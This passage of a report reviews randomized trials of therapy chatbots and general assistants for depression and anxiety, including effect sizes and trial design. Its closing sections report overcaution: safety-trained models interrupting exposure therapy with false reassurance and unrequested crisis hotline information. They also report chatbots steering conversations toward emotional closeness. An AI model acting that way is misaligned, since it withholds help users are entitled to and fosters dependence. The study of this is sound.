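Agreeing on what counts as a pass is harder. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) examined how far developers can rely on expert judgments of chatbot replies in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing*, the experts were almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness, largely because they had trained in different clinical traditions. Even an agreed test would cover only the chatbot, not who uses it, for how long, or whether anyone would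 notice a user getting worse.

### Where the two sides disagree

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 distressed people have open access to a chatbot, which helps 100 of them and seriously harms 5. A clinic that screens users reaches only 400 of the 1,000, helps 40 and seriously harms 1. The clinic harms 4 fewer people but also helps 60 fewer, so it does better only if one serious harm outweighs helping 15 people. If supervision doubled the number of people the clinic helped, from 40 to 80, the clinic would do better if one serious harm outweighed helping 5 people.

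The two sides would put different numbers into this calculation, because they disagree about:

- How much chatbots help. Jacobson and Torous already disagree about this. If the benefit is close to zero, restricting access costs little.
- How often they cause serious harm. Supporters of open access stress that dangerous conversations are a tiny share of the total. Their opponents reply that one in a thousand of a billion users is a million people.
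- What supervision adds. A clinician may catch errors and make treatment work better, or may mostly add cost and delay.
- Whether limits and screening protect people. They may keep out those at greatest risk and curb dependence, or they may cut off a conversation when someone most needs it.
- Who would go without. In the example, the clinic doesn't reach 600 people. If they get no help, restriction has a high price. If they open ChatGPT instead, the clinic has not protected them from harm either.

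## What trials of purpose-built chatbots found

Most trials of purpose-built chatbots have found that people who use one for a few weeks end up less depressed than people who wait. Far fewer trials have compared a chatbot with another form of self-help. When the British company Limbic did so with 540 adults, its chatbot reduced depression and anxiety no more than a workbook did.

### Woebot against an e-book

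In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) describe what they believed was the first randomized trial of a text chatbot designed for therapy. Their team included staff of Woebot Labs, which made the chatbot, Woebot. They recruited 70 students aged 18 to 28 through social media at an American university. They used software to assign 34 students to two weeks with Woebot and the other 36 to receive a link to an e-book about depression in college students.

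Nearly half of the students scored in the moderately severe or severe range for depression. After two weeks, the average PHQ-9 depression score was 11.1 in the Woebot group and 13.7 in the e-book group, an effect size of 0.44. Anxiety did not differ between the groups. Among Woebot users, scores improved most on the PHQ-9 question about being slowed down or restless, with an effect size of 2.09, while scores on the question about feeling down barely changed (0.14).

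About 31 percent of the e-book group dropped out, compared with 9 percent of the Woebot group. Fitzpatrick and colleagues estimated the missing scores statistically, but nobody knows why those students left. The trial overstates Woebot's advantage if they quit because they already felt better, but may understate it if they quit because the e-book was useless to them.

The e-book explained depression and its treatments but taught no CBT, so the chatbot might have done better because of the conversation or because of the CBT exercises. Fitzpatrick and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended that future trials use an interactive CBT program as the comparison.

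A later trial compared four weeks of Woebot with a CBT group led by a clinician. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, describes Woebot as "noninferior" to the group, meaning it was not worse by more than an acceptable margin. But the review found no effect size or significance test reported for that trial, so the trial is weak evidence that Woebot can replace a therapist.

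### Therabot against a waitlist

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) published it in NEJM AI as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. The team, led from Dartmouth College, recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these.

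The team gave 106 people Therabot and put 104 on a waitlist. For four weeks the app prompted its users every day. For another four weeks they could keep using it, but the prompts stopped. Only seven people left the study over the eight weeks. Average PHQ-9 scores changed as follows:

| | Therabot | Waitlist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After four weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 points |
| After eight weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 points |

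Clinicians generally consider a 5-point drop meaningful for a patient. The average Therabot user's score had dropped by more than that by week four, and the average person on the waitlist came fairly close by week eight without any chatbot.

News coverage has mostly repeated a different number. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) announced a 51 percent average reduction in depressive symptoms, which describes the treated group alone over eight weeks. If 7.93 points is 51 percent of the starting score, that score was about

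7.93 / 0.51 ≈ 15.5

Random assignment usually gives two groups similar starting scores. If the waitlist also began at about 15.5, its improvement was

4.22 / 15.5 ≈ 27 percent

Therabot can be credited only with the difference between its users and the waitlist group, about 24 percent of the starting score. People on the waitlist also had more than half of the advertised 51 percent improvement. A 24 percent difference is still a good result for four weeks of daily prompts and a phone app, and better than many treatments achieve against a waitlist.

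The published effect sizes do subtract the waitlist's improvement. For depression they are 0.85 at four weeks and 0.90 at eight, which count as large. Their size depends on the choice of standard deviation, however. Dividing the 3.50-point difference by 0.85 gives 4.1, so the team must have divided by a spread of about 4 points. Individual changes in score varied more widely than that, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. Using this figure instead gives

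d = 3.50 / 6.1 ≈ 0.57

at four weeks and about 0.62 at eight, which count as medium. The smaller spread may be that of the starting scores, which lie close together when everyone has to be depressed to qualify. Researchers use both methods, so readers who compare Therabot's 0.85 with another product's effect size need to know which one each team chose.

The published effect size for anxiety was 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight. For worries about weight, it was 0.82 at four weeks and 0.63 at eight. These estimates are imprecise. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an outside review of the trial, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.38 to 1.30 for anxiety at four weeks, a range from a modest benefit to a very large one.

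The Mental Elf also points out that participants knew whether they had the chatbot, that about 27 percent were already receiving other treatment, and that around 60 percent had a university degree. Random assignment should have spread the people receiving other treatment across both groups, so that treatment probably didn't cause the difference in results. The education figure matters more for anyone who hopes Therabot will reach people with little access to care.

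On average, participants used Therabot for 6.2 hours and sent 260 messages, although one person sent only one message and another sent 1,557. They rated their bond with it, which researchers call the working alliance, at 3.59 on a five-point scale, similar to ratings of human therapists. Jacobson told Dartmouth that the symptom results were also comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". Both comparisons rely on studies of other patients, because the trial didn't include treatment by a therapist. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial comparing Therabot with an active control and with the same amount of time with a person.

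Because staff read the conversations, the trial can't show how much of the benefit would remain if someone downloaded Therabot and used it without supervision.

The public still can't use Therabot. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), it was in beta testing in July 2026, and several trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to start. Jacobson and Heinz have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring it to market, so they have a larger financial interest in the next results than they had in 2025.

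### Against group therapy and a workbook

A chatbot platform called Kai has been tested against a harder comparison, group therapy. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues worked with the platform to test it on 995 distressed university students in Israel in 2025. They assigned 336 students to the chatbot, 331 to group therapy and 328 to a waitlist for 12 weeks. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, the therapy groups met weekly for 90 minutes with licensed psychologists, while the chatbot users could write at any time and were encouraged to do so at least three times a week.

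On the GAD-7, which measures anxiety, chatbot users improved by 2.17 points more than students in group therapy and 2.15 points more than the waitlist group. Group therapy therefore reduced anxiety no more than waiting did, so this result does not show that the chatbot outperforms effective human therapy. On depression, Shoshani and colleagues report an advantage of 1.99 points over the waitlist and none over group therapy. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ among the three groups.

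Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, found that Kai's advantage in reducing anxiety persisted three months after the program ended. The paper covers 977 students in a trial with the same three groups and length, so it probably describes much the same people and shouldn't count as a replication.

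Limbic ran a trial close to the one the Woebot team had recommended. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression, recruited through Prolific. The researchers gave 322 of them Limbic Care, an app that teaches CBT through a generative chatbot, and gave the other 218 a digital workbook with the same CBT lessons and exercises. Both groups worked alone for six weeks. The researchers paid participants to complete weekly surveys but not to use the materials.

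People opened the app 9.6 times on average and spent 61 minutes in it, compared with 3.9 times and 16 minutes for the workbook. The real gap was probably a little smaller, because a tenth of the workbook group printed the workbook and their use couldn't be timed. Despite the extra use, the app didn't reduce symptoms more than the workbook did. PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.67 points with the app and 2.68 with the workbook, and GAD-7 scores fell by 2.46 and 3.13 points. About 83 percent of each group completed the final survey, so uneven dropout doesn't explain the result.

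This trial also shows how misleading a study without a comparison can be. If Limbic had tested only the app, it could have reported an effect size of 0.65 for depression from the start of the trial to the end, but the effect size for the workbook over the same period was 0.59.

Several differences between the trials could explain why Therabot beat its comparison and Limbic Care didn't. Limbic's comparison group had real CBT material. Its participants also started with milder symptoms, averaging about 10 on the PHQ-9, which left less room to improve, and they used the chatbot for one hour instead of six. Nobody prompted them through the app or read their conversations as they went. Because the trials differ in all these ways, we can't tell which difference mattered. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that users may need human supervision, or more encouragement to use the app's personalized sessions,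 for greater use to improve their health.

People who chose to do more of the app's guided therapy sessions did have a larger fall in anxiety. The authors rightly treat this as a lead for future research, because people who choose the most demanding part of an app may already be more motivated.

Limbic's own data are a reason for caution about results of that kind. To plan the trial, the company looked at patients in CBT with Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Those who had chosen to install Limbic Care improved by 0.8 points more on the GAD-7 than those who never logged in. That advantage did not appear in the trial, where the company assigned people at random. Perhaps the NHS patients who installed the app were keener on treatment. Or perhaps the app helps people who also have a therapist and adds little for people on their own, in which case using it alongside therapy matters more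 than the software itself. A randomized trial within the NHS service could decide between these explanations.

A smaller NHS trial tested Wysa, another mental health chatbot, on people waiting for therapy. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports nearly identical average changes in depression scores over 12 weeks, 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without. But researchers lost touch with 30 of the 76 participants, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports no benefit for women during pregnancy or after birth.

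The table gives the extra improvement in depression scores that each chatbot's users had over the comparison group by the end of the trial.

| Chatbot | Participants | Comparison | Length | Extra improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | 70 students | E-book | 2 weeks | 2.5 points |
| Therabot | 210 adults | Waitlist | 8 weeks | 3.7 points |
| Kai | 995 students | Waitlist | 12 weeks | 2.0 points |
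| Limbic Care | 540 adults | CBT workbook | 6 weeks | None |
| Wysa | 76 NHS patients | Waiting for therapy | 12 weeks | Almost none |

### Skill at therapy and recovery from illness

*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a more favorable result for Limbic on a different measure, how well its software conducts a session of CBT. In the study, 227 people each had one live conversation with a general model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), one of those models plus Limbic's software, or a licensed CBT therapist.

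Limbic calls this software a "cognitive layer". It checks each user message for signs of crisis or a particular clinical problem and adjusts the model's instructions accordingly. It then checks the model's draft before the user sees it. Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors also use to judge trainee therapists.

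According to Limbic's summary of the study, models with the layer scored higher than the therapists and, on average, 43 percent higher than models without it. Users rated their alliance with the software about the same as with a person. The improvement was similar for all four models, which is good evidence that specialist software around a general model can change how the model conducts therapy.

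The trial is weaker evidence about human therapists. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* reports that only six took part, and they had to work by text, without the patient's face or voice. A single session also gives therapists little chance to use what they would learn about someone over months. Dolan's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (2026) describes a separate study in which chatbots, rated on a scale also used for human therapists, showed remarkable empathy but did not consistently adapt CBT techniques to the individual.

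A high skill score may also not help users recover. The Limbic Care app in the workbook trial used the cognitive layer too, and its users recovered no faster than people given a PDF. The company reports that 52 percent of real-world users with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33 percent of those with less. But the layer is most active during structured sessions, so users with high exposure had often chosen to do more therapy. The same kind of comparison had suggested a 0.8-point advantage in the NHS data.

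### Ash without a comparison group

Among studies of purpose-built chatbots, the one on Ash comes closest to open access. In *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed people who had responded to advertisements on Meta's platforms and used the app as they liked, though clinicians reviewed conversations that the software flagged as risky. Hull works for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

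Over ten weeks, the average PHQ-9 score fell from 15.5 to 10.2, an effect size of 0.93, and the average GAD-7 score fell from 13.1 to 9.4. But about 48 percent of users hardly improved, while 42 percent improved gradually and 10 percent improved quickly. A quarter of the users were also in therapy, and more than a third were taking psychiatric medication.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this improvement Ash caused. Hull and colleagues compare the result with figures from other research, including an average improvement of 16 percent in the control groups of psychotherapy trials. Therabot's waitlist group is a closer match, because those people also answered advertisements on Meta's platforms and apparently started from about the same score. They improved by 27 percent, or 4.2 points, in eight weeks, while Ash's users improved by 5.3 points in ten weeks. On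 that rough comparison, Ash may have added about 1 point.

Even this may be too favorable, because Hull and colleagues analyzed only 305 of the 1,808 user records they reviewed. They included only people who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, which excludes anyone who disliked Ash and left in the first days. The study is therefore more useful for describing people who keep using a therapy app than for predicting what will happen to someone who downloads one.

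### Volunteers, prompts and ordinary use

Advertisements attract people who are already looking for help and don't mind getting it from software. The Wysa trial instead offered a chatbot to a health service's patients. Researchers screened 2,161 people, invited 625 and got consent from 99, about one in six of those invited. Some were probably refusing the research rather than the app, but the low uptake should concern a clinic that expects most of its waiting list to use a chatbot.

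People also use these products less over time. Limbic Care's users spent 21 minutes in the app in the first week and 5 minutes in the sixth. Of the Ash users Hull and colleagues analyzed, 97 percent had a session in the first two weeks and 43 percent had one in weeks seven to ten. Some stopped because they felt better, but only about 22 percent of those who quit before week six had already improved.

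Use can be lower still outside research. Limbic's real-world analysis covers 19,674 conversations from 8,920 people, or about two each, compared with Therabot's 24 days of use. The comparison is rough because the company may not have analyzed every conversation. Therabot's participants had daily prompts, and people in any trial know that researchers will ask how they are getting on. A health service that wants similar results may have to pay for similar reminders.

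Follow-up has been short for nearly all of these products. In the Woebot trial, it ended at two weeks. Therabot's eight-week results come from people who could still use the chatbot, so they don't show whether the benefit lasts without it. Knowing that matters because depression often returns, and it would help in deciding how long a course of use should be.

All the symptom scores above are self-reported, usually by people who knew which treatment they had. The workbook trial is less prone to bias from this because both groups received something that looked like treatment, and in that trial the difference between the groups disappeared. Interviewers who didn't know each person's group could check whether the improvement is as large as users report.

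### Combining the trials

Reviews of many trials report similar short-term results. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found consistent short-term reductions in depression but mixed results for anxiety.

A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes into one number, which makes the estimate more precise but can make it harder to interpret. Therabot's advantage over a waitlist was 3.7 points, and Limbic Care's advantage over a workbook was zero. Their simple average, a little under 2 points, isn't a useful estimate of the benefit for a patient who would otherwise wait or for one who already has a good workbook.

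In the most recent meta-analysis, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier reviews for mixing age groups, products and comparisons. They separate trials in university students by how demanding the comparison was and how the chatbot worked. That is the right way to pool these trials, but it leaves fewer of them in each category, and students are already the group that researchers have studied most.

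The pooled results also partly reflect older technology. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, a meta-analysis of CBT chatbots, includes Woebot, a scripted program. An average that includes scripted programs is a poor predictor of the effect of a chatbot that generates its own replies.

### What a trial shows about the next version

A drug trial applies to every later pill with the same ingredient and dose, but a chatbot's software can change after its trial. Every participant in the 2017 trial used the same Woebot decision tree, which did not change during the study. A company could have relied on that result as long as it sold that exact program, but it would have needed new evidence once it rewrote the lessons. Woebot's makers also developed other versions, and the one in *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in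 Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety* added elements of interpersonal therapy and dialectical behavior therapy.

Even a small change to a generative chatbot can affect every reply. If Therabot's developers replaced the underlying model with a newer one but kept the same training dialogues, the new version would probably still teach CBT, and people would probably still like talking to it. It might follow instructions better, or it might be more likely to agree with a user's distorted belief about food. The developers couldn't tell which from the 2025 trial, because no participant talked to the new model.

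Symptom benefit is likely to carry over better than safety. Benefit is an average over thousands of ordinary exchanges, and most of those would survive an update. Serious harm may depend on one reply to one unusual message. Trials are also too small to measure rare harm in the first place. None of the 322 people with Limbic Care had a serious adverse event. If the true risk per user were *p*, the chance of seeing none in 322 people would be

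(1 − p)³²²

which is about 5 percent when *p* is 0.93 percent. The trial is therefore compatible with a risk of almost 1 in 100, and it excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others.

Repeating a full trial for every update would take longer than the updates themselves. Developers could instead rerun a fixed set of safety tests and blind ratings on each version, and run new trials only for major changes. Limbic's skill study gives this some support, because the same layer raised ratings by a similar amount on four different models. But until someone shows that such ratings predict recovery, they can show only that the new version conducts therapy as well as the old one, and the workbook trial gives reason to doubt that this is enough.

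Trial results can appear after the chatbot has been withdrawn. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, a randomized trial published in 2026, tested eight weeks of Woebot in people distressed by ringing in their ears. Woebot's makers had withdrawn the app by the time the trial was published.

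## Trials of general assistants and direct comparisons

Two randomized trials have compared ChatGPT directly with a purpose-built chatbot. In one, both chatbots reduced depression by almost the same amount. In the other, the purpose-built chatbot did better, though an odd result elsewhere in the trial makes that advantage hard to trust. Both trials assigned people a course of ChatGPT use, so neither tested it the way most people use it.

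### ChatMind against ChatGPT

Kuta, Novak and colleagues published *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* in JMIR Mental Health in April 2026. They recruited English-speaking adults through online advertisements and a well-being app, and 147 people completed the first questionnaires. For three weeks, 44 of them used the therapy app ChatMind, 60 used ChatGPT, and 43 got nothing. Kuta had worked for the company that owns ChatMind and had helped develop the app, but researchers outside the company analyzed the data.

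ChatMind is a generative chatbot with instructions based on solution-focused therapy, a brief treatment that concentrates on what a person can change. It asked users what was wrong and what they hoped for, then helped them choose a small step. The researchers asked ChatMind users to complete three sessions a week of about 10 to 30 minutes each. They told the ChatGPT group to treat ChatGPT as a therapy chatbot and talk to it about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for at least 10 minutes. Most of the ChatGPT conversations ran on GPT-4o, then the main model in the free app.

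The table gives each group's extra improvement over the group that got nothing.

| | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 2.67 points (d = 0.47) | 2.47 points (d = 0.44) |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 1.98 points (d = 0.37) | 1.41 points (d = 0.27) |

Only the PHQ-9 results were statistically significant. Neither chatbot clearly improved well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire, which also asks how much depression interferes with daily life. Both PHQ-9 results were smaller than the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues treat as the smallest clinically important difference.

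ChatMind's users improved by 0.19 points more than ChatGPT's, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favor to 2.20 points in ChatGPT's. Either chatbot could therefore be better than the other by nearly as much as the whole benefit of using a chatbot, so the similar scores don't prove that the two are equally good.

The trial was too small to narrow that range. Its planners wanted enough people to detect an effect size of 1.24, which is larger than Therabot's against a waitlist. By a common rule of thumb, a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if each group has about 16/d² people. A small advantage of 0.2, which might still matter across millions of users, would need

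16 / 0.2² = 400

people in each group. With groups of 44 and 60, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.56, and fewer people than that finished.

In the ChatMind group, 39 percent completed all nine sessions, compared with 62 percent of the ChatGPT group. ChatMind was harder to start because users needed a promotional code. The researchers also tracked ChatMind sessions through the app but relied on ChatGPT users to confirm each week that they had done theirs, so the true gap may be smaller.

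The dropout figures are confusing. The paper lists 66 percent of the ChatMind group and 47 percent of the ChatGPT group as dropouts, but also reports that 64 percent and 60 percent completed the final survey. The main analysis covered everyone assigned to a group. When Kuta and colleagues looked only at people who completed the study as instructed, depression fell slightly more among ChatGPT users.

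The results also provide little evidence about psychiatric patients, because the researchers excluded anyone in treatment for a psychiatric condition and describe their participants as people who weren't seeking treatment. A clinic choosing between ChatMind and ChatGPT would be treating a different group.

### Nancy against ChatGPT

A larger trial favored the purpose-built product. In the August preprint *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report assigning 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild depression or anxiety to Nancy, ChatGPT, an educational e-book or a waitlist for 28 days. Nancy runs on PsyLLM, a language model specialized for counseling. ChatMind adds instructions and software to a generative model, so Nancy may differ more from ChatGPT than ChatMind does.

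Nancy's users improved more than every other group:

| Nancy's advantage over | PHQ-9 | GAD-7 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.13 points | 1.58 points |
| Waitlist | 2.95 points | 1.90 points |
| E-book | 5.81 points | 3.35 points |

Zhu and colleagues compare each group with Nancy, but subtraction gives the other comparisons. On the PHQ-9, ChatGPT's advantage over the waitlist was

2.95 − 2.13 = 0.82 points

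and the e-book group's was

2.95 − 5.81 = −2.86 points.

On the GAD-7, the ChatGPT group did only 0.32 points better than the waitlist, and the e-book group did 1.45 points worse. The published PHQ-9 differences have margins of error of about 1.5 points. If the differences calculated by subtraction are about as uncertain, ChatGPT may not have helped with depression in this trial, but the e-book result is unlikely to be due to chance.

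People given a book about mental health unexpectedly ended up almost 3 points more depressed than people who waited. They may have hoped for a chatbot, been disappointed to get reading material, and rated themselves as worse. If many dropped out, the result depends heavily on how the researchers estimated the missing scores. An error in the data is also possible. Limbic's workbook, by contrast, worked as well as its chatbot.

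The oddity also makes Nancy's lead over ChatGPT less convincing. The problem in the e-book group shifted its score by more than the 2.13 points separating the two chatbots. A milder form of it could have affected the ChatGPT group, for example if people had signed up to try something new and were given an app they already had. That would make Nancy look better even if the two chatbots were equally good.

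Other measures don't show why Nancy's users did better. Users rated Nancy and ChatGPT almost the same for empathy, and they typically exchanged about 17 turns with Nancy and 16 with ChatGPT on days they used their chatbot. A separate questionnaire on positive and negative emotions found no significant difference among the four groups, which is surprising because depression scores in two of them differed by 5.8 points.

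Zhu's trial is still the best evidence that specialization helps, because it randomized far more people than Kuta's and found an advantage in both depression and anxiety. The two trials don't strictly contradict each other, since Kuta's confidence interval includes a 2-point lead for the purpose-built chatbot, and its interval for ChatGPT's benefit over no treatment (0.3 to 4.6 points) includes Zhu's 0.8. A much smaller one-week comparison, *Moodie* (2026), found that a chatbot built to ease the fear of missing out did so about as well as GPT-4o, though the specialized chatbot's users felt a stronger emotional connection to it.

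### Assigned use in both trials

The ChatGPT users in Kuta's trial had much of what supporters of clinical deployment want. The researchers decided who could take part, the purpose and number of the conversations, and when they would stop, and they sent reminders twice a week. Zhu and colleagues also chose participants by their symptoms and assigned ChatGPT for a fixed period. People who use ChatGPT at home have no such screening, assigned purpose, schedule or reminders.

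Both trials therefore compare products within a structured arrangement. If ChatGPT matches ChatMind, a clinic might reasonably give its patients ChatGPT on a schedule. If Nancy is better than ChatGPT, a clinic should prefer Nancy. But neither result would show that people who use these products on their own, as they like, benefit as much. A trial by OpenAI and MIT doesn't show this either, because it asked people to use ChatGPT every day.

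People with open access could use a chatbot more or less than trial participants do. Many would probably have a few conversations and stop, since use of digital mental health programs tends to drop outside trials, as Varadarajan and colleagues also note. Others may end up talking to ChatGPT for hours a day. An average result from a trial of three short conversations a week doesn't describe either group well.

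*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models. Of these, 37 used written cases or simulations, and only 7 involved live use or data collected in real time. The review concludes that the evidence is too weak to support routine unsupervised use, particularly for diagnosis, crisis response or therapy. But it excluded self-help outside clinical care, so it doesn't cover people who confide in ChatGPT at home.

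### A trial of all four combinations

Researchers could separate the effect of the product from the effect of how it is used by randomly assigning people to a purpose-built chatbot or ChatGPT, each either on a set course or with open use. Both chatbots should run on language models of similar ability, or a difference in results might only reflect that one model was newer. On the set course, users would have three scheduled sessions a week for eight weeks, reminders, and a clinician who read any conversation the software flagged. The open groups would get the app and no instructions. Researchers would measure everyone's symptoms at the start, after eight weeks and after six months. They should contact the open groups as little as possible between these measurements, because regular questions about mood are a form of monitoring.

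Suppose, using invented numbers, that PHQ-9 scores improved by these amounts more than on a waitlist:

| | Set course | Open use |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose-built chatbot** | 6 points | 4 points |
| **ChatGPT** | 5 points | 1 point |

Averaged over both arrangements, the purpose-built chatbot is better by

(6 + 4)/2 − (5 + 1)/2 = 2 points.

Averaged over both chatbots, the set course is better by

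(6 + 5)/2 − (4 + 1)/2 = 3 points.

Most public argument compares a supervised therapy chatbot with ChatGPT used at home. That comparison gives a gap of 5 points, and crediting all of it to the product would be a serious mistake. Kuta's and Zhu's trials make only the comparison in the left column, where the gap is 1 point. In this example, the choice of product matters three times as much when use is open, so a trial with assigned sessions would understate the value of steering the public toward therapy apps.

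By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting an average difference of 0.2 between the products would take about 800 people, and the same 800 could be used to compare the arrangements. Testing whether the product matters more under open use would take about four times as many, because it means subtracting one uncertain difference from another. A cheaper first trial could test whether structure improves the chatbot people already have, by assigning 400 people to use ChatGPT on a schedule and 400 to use it freely.

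Even the full trial couldn't measure what screening achieves, because researchers would have to screen everyone for suicide risk and psychosis. The open groups would therefore be at lower risk than the public. Researchers also can't stop participants from using ChatGPT on their own. Kuta's team told its untreated group not to use chatbots for psychological help, but had to trust participants to comply.

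### Following a chatbot's advice

Recruiting thousands of people for such a trial is feasible. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, enrolled 2,302 British adults in a trial of GPT-4o and kept about 95 percent of them to the end (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Some of the team also had ties to Limbic.

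Each person had one 20-minute conversation. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to GPT-4o about hobbies and interests. The researchers also varied the model's instructions, including whether these contained personal details such as the user's age and questionnaire answers. They followed up with participants two to three weeks later.

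About 76 percent of those who discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 60 percent of the hobby group, who also received suggestions. Among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62 percent reported following it. They were no less likely to follow advice with serious consequences than advice that would change little. Giving the model personal details slightly raised the share who followed its advice, from 74 to 78 percent.

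The advice didn't make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. The team combined ten questionnaires on mood, stress and life satisfaction into a single well-being score. People who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group immediately after the conversation, and about the same at follow-up. People who had followed their advice were doing better than people who hadn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group, so those who followed advice may have been more motivated to change something in their lives.

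The trial is a weak test of treatment because most participants had fairly minor problems and each had only one conversation, whereas Therabot's users averaged more than six hours. Everyone talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether talking to it is better than not talking at all. It does show that a chatbot can change what people do without lastingly improving how they feel. The quality of its advice therefore matters even if its therapeutic effect is close to zero.

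GPT-4o rarely gave bad advice under these conditions. Luettgau and colleagues built a filter that caught potentially harmful replies, about 1 in 1,100, and had the model write new ones. Without the filter, which ChatGPT's ordinary users did not have, 22 participants, or about 1 percent, would have seen at least one such reply. Instructing the model to be careful did not lower the rate of such replies.

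Around 6 to 8 percent of people in every group had clearly worse depression or anxiety at follow-up, including the group that had only talked about hobbies. Some people get worse over any three-week period, so a report that a user got worse after talking to a chatbot doesn't by itself show that the chatbot caused it.

Other trials also found brief benefits. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people who had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot felt happier afterwards than people who wrote about the same topics in a journal. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial of models that researchers had adjusted to seek or avoid a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking versions made people feel better during conversations, but this effect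 shrank with repetition, and depression, anxiety and loneliness did not improve.

Repeated use may change people's view of a chatbot even when it doesn't change their health. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. Changes in how competent, useful and close participants found the chatbot depended more on repeated contact than on whether it remembered them. In a pilot, the researchers noticed the model making some conversations more emotional, so they rewrote its instructions before the main study. A trial can therefore test a safer version of a general assistant than the one people use at home.

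### General assistants as therapists

Symptom scores don't show how well a chatbot handles a conversation. Scholich, Barr and colleagues gave general-purpose chatbots and licensed therapists the same mental health scenarios (*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, 2025). According to a summary in *Embodied Empathy* (Ye, Phang and colleagues, 2026), the therapists asked people to say more and kept exploring the problem, while the chatbots reassured too much and gave advice too early. If a user says a partner has grown distant, for example, tips for better communication may be sensible but miss that the user is afraid of the partner.

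Safety training can cause a different problem. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. A patient in this treatment retells a traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress, so that the memory gradually becomes less frightening. The models often interrupted this exercise to calm the patient by turning attention back to the present, offer false reassurance or add crisis hotline information.

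All four models scored above 0.9 out of 1 for acknowledging what the patient had said, but in the most severe scenarios three of them scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for giving a therapeutically appropriate reply. The models also did CBT exercises on distorted thoughts, and one completed 92 percent of the ordinary exercises but only 71 percent of those with more severe thoughts. Three AI models did the scoring and no patients took part, so these results show departures from the treatment method, not actual harm.

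Whether an interruption is a fault depends partly on how people access the chatbot. A therapist who assigns an exposure exercise has judged that the patient can tolerate it and can step in if that was wrong. Someone describing an assault to ChatGPT alone at night has no such protection, so a calming reply may be the better default. Safety behavior suited to open access can make the same model worse at supervised treatment. A clinic might therefore need a version with different settings, which is a stronger reason for purpose-built chatbots than any claim that they are generally more skilled. Specialized chatbots are not always more skilled, and Suhas and colleagues cite work by Rzadeczka and colleagues in which general models beat dedicated therapy chatbots on 67 percent of measures of correcting biased thinking.

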